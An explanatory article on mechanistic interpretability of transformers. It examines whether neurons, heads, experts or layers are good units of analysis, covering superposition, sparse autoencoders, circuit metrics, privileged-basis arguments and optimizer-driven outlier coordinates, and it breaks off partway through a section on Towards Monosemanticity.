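# Are neurons, attention heads, experts and layers the right units for understanding what a neural network computes?

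## The parts of a transformer, and what would make a part the right unit

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the network's internal activations and weights, whereas ordinary testing looks only at its behaviour. Most of their work concerns the transformer, the architecture used in most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer has only a few types of part, repeated many times: layers, the attention heads and neurons inside them, and in some models larger blocks called experts. These parts are already defined by the architecture, with clear boundaries, so an obvious way to study a network is to ask what each one does.

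Explaining a network through its parts works only if each part does something a person can describe on its own. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), early work often explained individual neurons, and researchers began looking for other objects once they suspected that representations might not correspond to neurons. Researchers have to choose the units before any analysis, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that with incorrect assumptions about a network's basic units, "our analyses will be doomed".

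Suppose a researcher gives a language model the words "The parents", and the model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. When the researcher switches off one attention head, that difference disappears. The same thing happens with other plural subjects, so the researcher calls the head "the agreement head" in the notes.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that removing this head, in this way, on these prompts, damages agreement. Naming the head for agreement also implies that it does the same thing on untested text, such as source code or French, that it does little else, and that agreement depends on it more than on other heads. The naming also assumes that a single head is the kind of unit that has a function. The function might instead belong to part of the head, or to several heads acting together, of which only this one has a noticeable effect when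 removed.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position* for a different behaviour, a model's refusal of harmful requests. An experiment can show that intervening on a layer's activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). They give "What does this head do?" as an example of a question that doesn't state its real target.

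### From tokens to layers

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each layer then contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, and both add their output to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer $i$ as

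$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. At any depth, then, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

This running sum is a large part of why researchers hope they can study the parts separately. Each contribution is a separate term, so researchers can remove one and observe what changes. But each later block applies nonlinear operations to the whole sum, so the effects of the terms don't necessarily add up.

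Attention blocks move information between positions, and each block contains several heads working in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for the current position and every earlier one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

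Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, $o_i$ is the head's output there, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the small space in which the head operates. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the *QK circuit*, which determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the *OV circuit*, which determines what it copies from them.

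Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the heads of a layer are independent and additive. This is hard to see in the usual description of attention, which stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. But splitting that matrix into blocks, one per head, turns the product into a sum with one term for each head, so a head is a genuine unit of the arithmetic.

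Results from small models in the same paper already gave reason to doubt that an attention head is also a unit of function. For example, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK circuit makes the positions of "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition is attending. Elhage and colleagues called such cases bugs and saw them frequently. They also pointed out that a head may have a weight of zero for some function only because another head already performs it.

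The MLP block treats each position separately. Many current models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated version:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, is smooth, close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $z$ for strongly positive ones. A *neuron* is one entry $h_k$ of the vector $h$. The second formula, the down-projection, amounts to $m = \sum_k h_k w_k$, where $w_k$ is the $k$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Each neuron therefore adds one fixed direction to the stream, scaled by its activation $h_k$. The entries of $m$ are not neurons, since each mixes all the neurons of the layer. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, the neurons form a privileged basis,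 a set of axes with which there is some reason to expect features to align.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, such as DeepSeek-V3, replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts. A learned router scores the experts for each token and activates only a few of them:

$$m = \sum_{e \in T(x)} g_e(x)\, E_e(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of experts chosen for this token, $E_e$ is the MLP of expert $e$ and $g_e$ its weight. Each expert has neurons of its own, so the parts nest, neuron within expert within layer. *Component* is the general word for a part of any of these sizes.

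### Features, superposition and circuits

Besides the components its architecture defines, a network has *features*, which are properties of the input, or of the model's own intermediate state, that the network has learned to represent and use. Examples might be that the text is in French or that a quotation is still open. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature both to predict the presence of its concept and to have a causal effect, so that raising or suppressing it changes the related behaviour. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space and measure its strength by projecting the activations onto that direction. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

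A neuron that responds to one describable thing is *monosemantic*, and one that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. If only the first feature is present, projecting onto the three directions gives $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and discarding the negative values leaves only the first feature. If two are present, the projection is still $\tfrac12$ for each of them and $-1$ for the absent one. If all three are present, the vectors cancel to zero, which is the same result as when none is present. The scheme works well as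 long as features seldom occur together, but it makes individual neurons harder to interpret because every feature affects at least one neuron that other features also affect.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

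To look for features that do not line up with neurons, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). From an activation vector $x$ it computes a much longer vector

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

in which $g$ is a nonlinearity, and it then rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the entries of $f$ as the weights. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while keeping few entries of $f$ active at once. The average number active is called *L0*, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. Researchers treat the entries as features, and these are often easier to describe than neurons. They are still the product of one training run on one objective, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* stresses that they are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity.

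A *circuit* is a small set of units and their connections that accounts for a behaviour. The units can be whole heads and layers, single neurons, or SAE features, so any problem with the chosen units is also a problem for the circuit. To test a circuit or a single component, researchers use *ablation*, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and letting the rest of the model run. Using the average disrupts the model less, since zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training.

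### Four ways for components and features to match

Components and features can match up in four ways, each with different consequences for the researcher with the agreement head. The examples below are invented.

In a *one-to-one* match, a neuron is active only on the names of weekdays, and no other neuron carries that information. Ablating it removes the model's information about weekdays and affects nothing else, so the label "weekday neuron" is correct.

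One component can have many features. Suppose an attention head copies surnames forward in news stories and, in source code, finds the opening bracket that matches a closing bracket. A researcher who tests only news stories ablates the head, sees that the model no longer repeats surnames correctly, and calls it a surname head. The measurement is sound, but the label leaves out everything the head does in code. Anyone who later removes the head to stop a model from repeating names will also make it worse at programming.

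*One feature over many components* leads to the opposite mistake. Suppose forty neurons each become slightly active when the text is in French, and none of them does anything else. Ablating any one of them changes almost nothing, because the other thirty-nine remain. A researcher who examined neurons one at a time would find none that responds strongly to French, and might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the language.

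In a *many-to-many* match, three heads share three operations. Heads A and B together find the subject of a sentence, B and C find the speaker of a quotation, and A and C find the last number mentioned. Ablating B weakens the first two operations but destroys neither. No short label fits B, even though each operation is simple to describe.

Whether a part is the right unit can depend on its size. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with each item in a module represented across all of that module's units. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". In a transformer organized this way, layers or experts would be good units of analysis, but individual neurons would not.

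Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can also depend on the observer's vocabulary. A neuron active on "Monday" and "Friday" looks polysemantic to someone who has no concept of weekdays. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description but are still coherent units of information for the network. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated inputs may therefore be tracking a single concept that people have no word for.

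The idea that concepts need not align with individual neurons predates transformers. Arora and colleagues credit it to Paul Smolensky's work of 1986, the year his chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" appeared in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Smolensky's *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) described concepts as patterns of activity over large numbers of units, each with a much finer-grained meaning than the concept. Hinton and colleagues contrasted this kind of representation with "local" representation, which uses one unit for each entity. They granted that local representation is easier to understand, but warned that the feeling of understanding can be illusory when the computation depends on a whole distributed pattern.

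### Telling the cases apart

Researchers have several tests for which kind of match they are facing, and the tests measure different things.

One test is whether a single description of a component holds over everything the model processes. A list of the component's strongest activations is a poor guide, because a neuron may respond to one clear kind of input when most active but to a mix of inputs at the moderate levels where it usually operates. The description should predict when the component is active on text that wasn't used to write it. Joshi and colleagues point out that even a good score on such predictions establishes a correlation, not the component's causal role, and automated scoring methods have given high scores to random structure.

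Ablating a component supplies the causal half of the evidence if it has the predicted effect and no others. People often don't check for other effects, because that means measuring behaviours they weren't interested in. For example, ablating a supposed agreement head should not affect how the model handles arithmetic, French or code. An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret, since other components may compensate for the loss.

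A further test counts how many units a circuit needs. Let $m(C,x)$ now stand for some measure of the behaviour on input $x$ when only circuit $C$ is intact and the researcher has ablated everything else. For agreement, a natural measure is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Write $M$ for the full model, $\varnothing$ for the model with every unit ablated, and $\overline{C}$ for everything outside the circuit. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, then define

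$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}$$

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(\overline{C},x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)\,]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives when only the circuit is left, and the ideal is 1. Completeness is the share that survives when only the circuit is gone, and the ideal, a little confusingly, is 0. Suppose the full model averages a logit difference of 5.0, the fully ablated model 1.0, the circuit alone 4.6, and the model without the circuit 1.8. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4.0, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.8/4.0, or 0.2. The circuit can do nearly all of the task by itself, but a fifth of the behaviour survives its removal, so something outside it contributes too.

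The full model, treated as a circuit, scores a perfect 1 and 0, so the scores mean little without the circuit's size. It is more informative to compare how many units of each kind, such as neurons or SAE features, are needed to reach the same faithfulness on the same task. These counts depend on convention; Arora and colleagues, for example, count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. A small circuit shows that a behaviour is concentrated in few units, but each of those units may also contribute to many other behaviours.

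The last test checks whether the boundaries between components make a decomposition less accurate. A researcher trains two learned decompositions of the same activations, one in which each entry must stay within a single component, such as an attention head, and one in which an entry may spread over several. If the confined version reconstructs the activations as well as the free one at the same L0, the boundaries do no harm. If it does clearly worse, they probably split something that belongs together. Learned decompositions are not unique, so a small gap may come from the training method. The result is more trustworthy if it recurs across dictionary sizes and training runs.

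## The residual stream and the privileged-basis argument

In some parts of a transformer, an engineer could rotate the coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the function the model computes. Nothing about the function then makes a feature more likely to line up with one coordinate than with a mixture of several. In other parts, no adjustment of the weights would preserve the function after such a rotation. Applying this privileged-basis argument requires only a description of the architecture, not measurements of a trained model.

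### Rotating the residual stream

Elhage and colleagues applied the argument to the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every block multiplies the stream by a matrix to read from it, and multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it back. Let $W_{\text{in}}$ stand for any matrix that reads from the stream, $W_{\text{out}}$ for any matrix that writes to it, $W_E$ for the embedding that turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ for the unembedding that turns the final vector into logits. Now pick a rotation $R$, so that $R^\top R = I$, and replace

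$$W_E \to R\,W_E, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to R\,W_{\text{out}}, \qquad W_U \to W_U R^\top$$

The stream now starts as $Rx$ instead of $x$. The first block computes $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R x = W_{\text{in}}x$, so everything inside the block is unchanged. Its output then passes through $R\,W_{\text{out}}$, which keeps the stream at $R$ times its old value. The same is true of each later block, and the logits are $W_U R^\top R x = W_U x$.

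Suppose coordinate 7 of the original model tracked whether the text was in French. In the rotated model, that information is spread across nearly every coordinate, and coordinate 7 holds a mixture of the original coordinates. The two models make identical predictions, so they have the same training loss.

Normalization layers complicate this slightly. Most models rescale the stream before a block reads it, often with RMSNorm:

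$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

The denominator depends only on the length of $x$, which a rotation preserves. (Without normalization, any invertible matrix could replace $R$, with its inverse replacing $R^\top$.) The learned gains $\gamma_i$ scale each coordinate separately, but this scaling is linear, so one can fold it into the next reading matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, a linear step that one can do in advance inside the matrices that write to the stream. After these changes the symmetry is exact. It is a symmetry of the function the trained network computes, however, and separate gains for each coordinate can still affect how training proceeds.

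### The same test for the other components

Neurons fail the test because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Take two neurons with inputs $z = (1, -1)$, and let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees. Using ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Rz) = (1.41,\ 0), \qquad R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

Rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it, and no later matrix can correct the difference for every input. For example, if $z = (-1, 1)$, rotating first gives $(-1.41, 0)$, which ReLU turns into the zero vector. Without the rotation, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $(0, 1)$, which no matrix can recover from the zero vector.

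Some changes still leave the network's output the same without mixing one neuron with another. One can reorder the neurons, or double a ReLU neuron's input and halve its output weights. In a gated MLP, one can flip the sign of a neuron's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ and of its column in $W_{\text{down}}$, so the sign of a gated neuron's activation is meaningful only together with its output direction.

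The MLP output is different because the nonlinearity has already acted. Its coordinates are those of the residual stream, so any rotation of the stream rotates them too. Arora and colleagues later measured the gap between the two bases in Llama 3.1 8B.

Inside an attention head, the value vectors $v_j = W_V x_j$ pass through a weighted average and then through $W_O$. Insert any invertible matrix $M$:

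$$W_O M^{-1} \sum_j A_{ij}\, M W_V x_j = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The individual value coordinates are therefore even more arbitrary than those of the residual stream. Query and key coordinates are similarly arbitrary, since the attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Rotary position embeddings, which Llama 3 uses, make them less arbitrary by rotating each pair of query and key coordinates at a different speed. This distinguishes the pairs from one another, but not the two axes within a pair.

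A rotation cannot mix whole heads, because each head has its own softmax. Suppose head 1 attends only to the first token and head 2 only to the second. Each head carries one number per token, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for head 1 and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for head 2, so together they output $(a_1, b_2)$. A 45-degree rotation across the heads would need a new head 1 that outputs $(a_1 - b_2)/\sqrt2$. But that head attends only to the first token, so it can output only $(a_1 - b_1)/\sqrt2$.

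Experts are separate for a similar reason. The router makes a discrete choice of experts for each token, so moving a neuron from one expert to another changes which tokens it processes. Layers run in a fixed order, and each applies nonlinear steps to the sum of what earlier layers produced, so swapping two layers generally changes what the network computes.

| Component or coordinates | Changes that leave the function the same | Privileged? |
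|---|---|---|
| Residual stream coordinates | Any rotation | No |
| Neurons | Reordering, some rescaling and sign flips | Yes, each axis |
| MLP output coordinates | Any rotation, along with the rest of the stream | No |
| Value coordinates inside a head | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Query and key coordinates inside a head | Any invertible matrix; far fewer with rotary embeddings | No, or only as pairs |
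| Whole heads | Reordering within a layer | Yes, as blocks |
| Experts | Reordering, along with the router's scores | Yes, as blocks |
| Layers | None in general | Yes, as blocks |

For heads, experts and layers, the test shows only that their boundaries exist in the computation. It doesn't show whether a head does one job or several, or whether several heads share a job, as the attention-superposition hypothesis proposes.

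### Why a privileged basis does not guarantee alignment

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) held that it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable only if there is a privileged basis. They also warned that features often don't align with a privileged basis, and used toy models to show why.

The simplest has $n$ artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes them into $m$ numbers and tries to recover them:

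$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. For example, $W$ can arrange three features in a triangle, 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. With no bias, the ReLU removes the interference of $-0.5$ that a single active feature causes in the other two, but when two features are active together, the model reconstructs each at half its strength.

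Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, the triangle's expected squared error is about 0.001, compared with about 0.017 for giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the third. In the experiments, networks trained on dense features kept only the most important ones, as many as they had dimensions, and superposition appeared as the features became sparser. Without the ReLU, superposition never appeared, because a linear network always loses more from interference than it gains from the extra features.

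This toy model has no privileged basis. Replacing $W$ with a rotated version $OW$ leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so the triangle can point anywhere. To create a privileged basis, Elhage, Hume and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. At low sparsity they found neurons that each represented one feature. As they made the data sparser, keeping the architecture the same, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds.

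This task did not need the hidden ReLU, and training found ways to bypass it when it could, such as large positive biases that keep the neurons in their linear range. The researchers therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires the nonlinearity, using $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Networks could do this computation in superposition too.

Activation functions seem to pull representations towards their own axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, George Bird (2025) built an activation function whose axes an experimenter can choose. It measures how far the activation vector extends along each chosen direction, applies a tanh to each positive result, and adds the directions together with those weights. Rotating the directions separates the function's axes from the standard coordinates, in which the computer stores the vector. Activations tended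 to line up with the function's axes even when the two differed. Bird's follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), linked the clustering of representations into discrete groups to activation functions that treat some directions differently from others. These results support the expectation that features will tend towards neurons, but they give no reason to expect similar alignment in the residual stream, which has no activation function.

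### Special coordinates in real residual streams

The coordinates of a trained model's residual stream don't look like random directions, as they would if the rotation argument were complete. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 at some point in a test batch. A feature of size 20 in a random direction would add only about 0.56 to a typical coordinate.

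Since any threshold is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. For one token's vector $x$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across its $d$ coordinates,

$$\mathrm{kurt}(x) = \frac1d \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, and so do the coordinates of a sum of several such directions. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so if features point in arbitrary directions, the average kurtosis over many tokens should be close to 3. Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers because it depends on the fourth power of each coordinate's deviation from the mean. For example, if 1,279 coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and one has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

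The measured kurtosis values were far above 3. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah applied a random rotation to the same activations, kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, as the theory predicts for an arbitrary basis. A value of 3 would not have ruled out a privileged basis, because features that align with coordinates can also produce it if their strengths follow a Gaussian.

Layer normalization was an obvious candidate for what was breaking the symmetry, because it acts on coordinates. The researchers trained a model with a version that does not subtract the mean and applies the same gain to every coordinate. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

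Another possible cause was floating-point arithmetic. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated all the weights of a trained model that used the coordinate-free normalization. The test loss was about 3.02 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), and the rotation changed it by far less than it varies between random seeds.

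That covered running a model but not training one, so they trained two more models. The first used a shared, fixed random rotation, applied wherever a layer reads from the stream and inverted wherever a layer writes to it, so all layers computed in one basis while the stream carried information in another. The second used an independent random rotation at every read and write. Both models performed essentially as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both.

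The shared-rotation model still had outliers, which appeared when the researchers looked at the vectors in the basis where the layers compute. With independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore follow the basis of the layers' weights and grow large mainly when all the layers use the same basis. This is strong evidence against the precision hypothesis, under which the outliers would appear in the stream's own coordinates.

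The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimizer that trains most language models. It keeps running averages $\hat m_i$ of the gradient and $\hat v_i$ of its square for every weight, and updates each weight by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. On the first step this reduces almost exactly to the sign of each gradient entry. Leaving out the factor $-\eta$, a gradient of $(3, 1)$ gives a step of $(1, 1)$. Rotate the weights by 45 degrees and the gradient becomes $(1.41, 2.83)$, which again gives $(1, 1)$, and rotating this back gives $(1.41, 0)$. The same gradient has produced a step in a different direction. Plain gradient descent steps along $(3, 1)$ in either case.

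Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed the privileged basis to the Adam optimizer. They had reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, had not trained a model without Adam, and allowed that a mechanism nobody had yet identified might be responsible.

### Tests with other optimizers

In 2024 Caples and Neuhaus ran the missing experiment on a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 during training with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. They chose such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The two runs therefore differed in number of steps as well as in the basis of their updates.

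*From Attention to Activation* (2024) has a cleaner control. Its optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages, then rotates the resulting update back. The method is still adaptive, but no longer in the coordinates where the model stores its weights. With OrthoAdam, the outliers almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) reviews earlier work that also found fewer outliers when researchers made Adam less adaptive.

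Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, worked out which optimizers respect rotations in general. Suppose an update depends only on the current gradient matrix $G$. It rotates along with the weights exactly when it has the form

$$\Delta = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

for some matrix-valued function $H$, because $GG^\top$ stays the same when a rotation $Q$ turns $G$ into $GQ$. Gradient descent fits, with $H$ a constant multiple of the identity. So does the core step of Muon, a newer optimizer that takes the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ and replaces it with $UV^\top$, which equals $(GG^\top)^{-1/2}G$ when the inverse exists. Shampoo also respects rotations, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not.

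Singh tested this inside attention heads, where rotating the query and key weights together does not change the function. Pairs of small transformers started from weights that differed only by such a rotation, and saw the same data in the same order. With SGD, the two models stayed equivalent up to rounding error, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56%. Training can therefore depend on coordinates that the architecture leaves arbitrary.

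The choice of coordinates can also affect how well Adam works. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trains transformers worse under some random rotations of the parameters, and that the harm grows as the rotation mixes parameters from more of the model.

Experiments with Muon show that Adam is not the only cause of outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent outliers because they make it difficult to quantize a model, meaning to store and compute its numbers with very few bits each. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam, 1,575.12 with Muon for everything except the embeddings, which kept Adam, and 361.35 with Muon for the embeddings too.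 Park and colleagues then tested two other changes: giving each normalization layer a single gain, and adding a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread out any outliers there. Excess kurtosis was 66.69 with the single gain alone, 703.23 with the matrix alone, and 0.04 with both.

The gains in normalization layers evidently matter here, although Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had removed them without effect. The two results are consistent if Adam and the gains can each produce outliers on their own, because a model trained with Adam would then still develop outliers without the gains.

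Even so, whether an optimizer respects rotations does not reliably predict the size of the outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest value in a vector to the median. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, above AdamW (a common variant of Adam), although Muon and Shampoo both respect rotations. Higher learning rates raised the ratio for every optimizer. Changing the optimizer only for fine-tuning had little effect in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), where models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two, and about the same on two.

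### Unusual statistics and concepts

A coordinate can have extreme values without carrying any information about the text. One that equals 20 at every token makes kurtosis high, but its value is the same whatever the input. A coordinate with an ordinary range might perfectly track which language the text is in and still leave kurtosis at 3.

Ablation makes it easy to confuse the two. In the example with 1,279 ordinary coordinates and one of size 20, setting the large one to zero shortens the whole vector, so the next normalization layer scales up the others by about 15%. The model's behaviour may change a good deal, and a researcher might conclude that the coordinate represented something important. Replacing the coordinate with its average would have no effect, because it never varies.

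Caples and Neuhaus mentioned early evidence that sparse autoencoder features align with the outlier coordinates, but gave no figures. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more directly whether axes have meaning, using 12 language models from six families. They separated the claim that the same axes recur in independently trained models from the claim that axes match concepts people can name.

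For each coordinate of one model, they found the best-correlated coordinate of another on a set of training sentences, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the coordinates. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference is tiny, but the correlation was higher with the original coordinates in all 12 pairs of models. Between small models trained from different random seeds, the difference was close to zero before training and grew during training, so most of it is learned.

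Matching coordinates to linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, gave a similar result. The original coordinates beat random rotations by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. The axes of a rotation that the researchers optimized to match these properties did far better than either, and a single such rotation worked about equally well for all 16 feature tasks. de Varda and colleagues call the original coordinates "partially canonical", and note that an axis can be privileged in this sense and still be polysemantic. They suggest that a stream coordinate may inherit some of its tuning from a few MLP neurons that write strongly to it, possibly because of the Adam optimizer, but they have not tested this.

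In 2026 Guda proposed looking for privileged structure relative to what the model is about to predict, instead of in fixed coordinates. The method removes the unembedding direction of the predicted token from the stream and sorts the remaining directions by how much they vary across prompts. Scrambling the most variable group at every generation step changed the output after about one token on average, compared with about 23 tokens for a random 12-dimensional subspace. Scrambling directions that vary a lot would probably have a large effect anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of the prediction. The groups also mix many stored coordinates, so the result doesn't support reading the residual stream one coordinate at a time.

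## Neurons against learned features in a one-layer language model

The privileged-basis argument is a reason to expect features to line up with neurons, and in image models some of them did. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. When they generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the images were full of curves. They also set the weights by hand to implement a curve-detection algorithm, and the hand-built neurons behaved much like the originals.

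In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied one neuron, 3b:379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by eye without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The images with strong activations were mostly curves, but strong activations are rare, and many images that activated the neuron weakly had no curve he could see. When the team weighted images by their activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, including faint curves he had missed.

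Another InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property, and found that the neuron responds separately to whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations between meanings.

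Even the curve neurons left gaps in the orientations they covered, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features that fill some of those gaps. By then most researchers had already switched from studying neurons to studying learned features, largely because of an experiment on a very small language model.

### The model and the dictionary

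*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studies a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions and its MLP has 512 ReLU neurons. In a one-layer model the MLP output goes almost directly to the logits, so researchers can read from the weights which next tokens a neuron or feature makes more likely.

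The team had first tried to train models whose neurons would be monosemantic from the start. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. This is because a polysemantic neuron can give a lower next-token prediction loss than a monosemantic one. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron, and the text contains four equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron is active only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

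So Bricken and colleagues left the model alone and decomposed its activations afterwards. They collected the 512 neuron activations at about 8 billion token positions and trained sparse autoencoders to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1, \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

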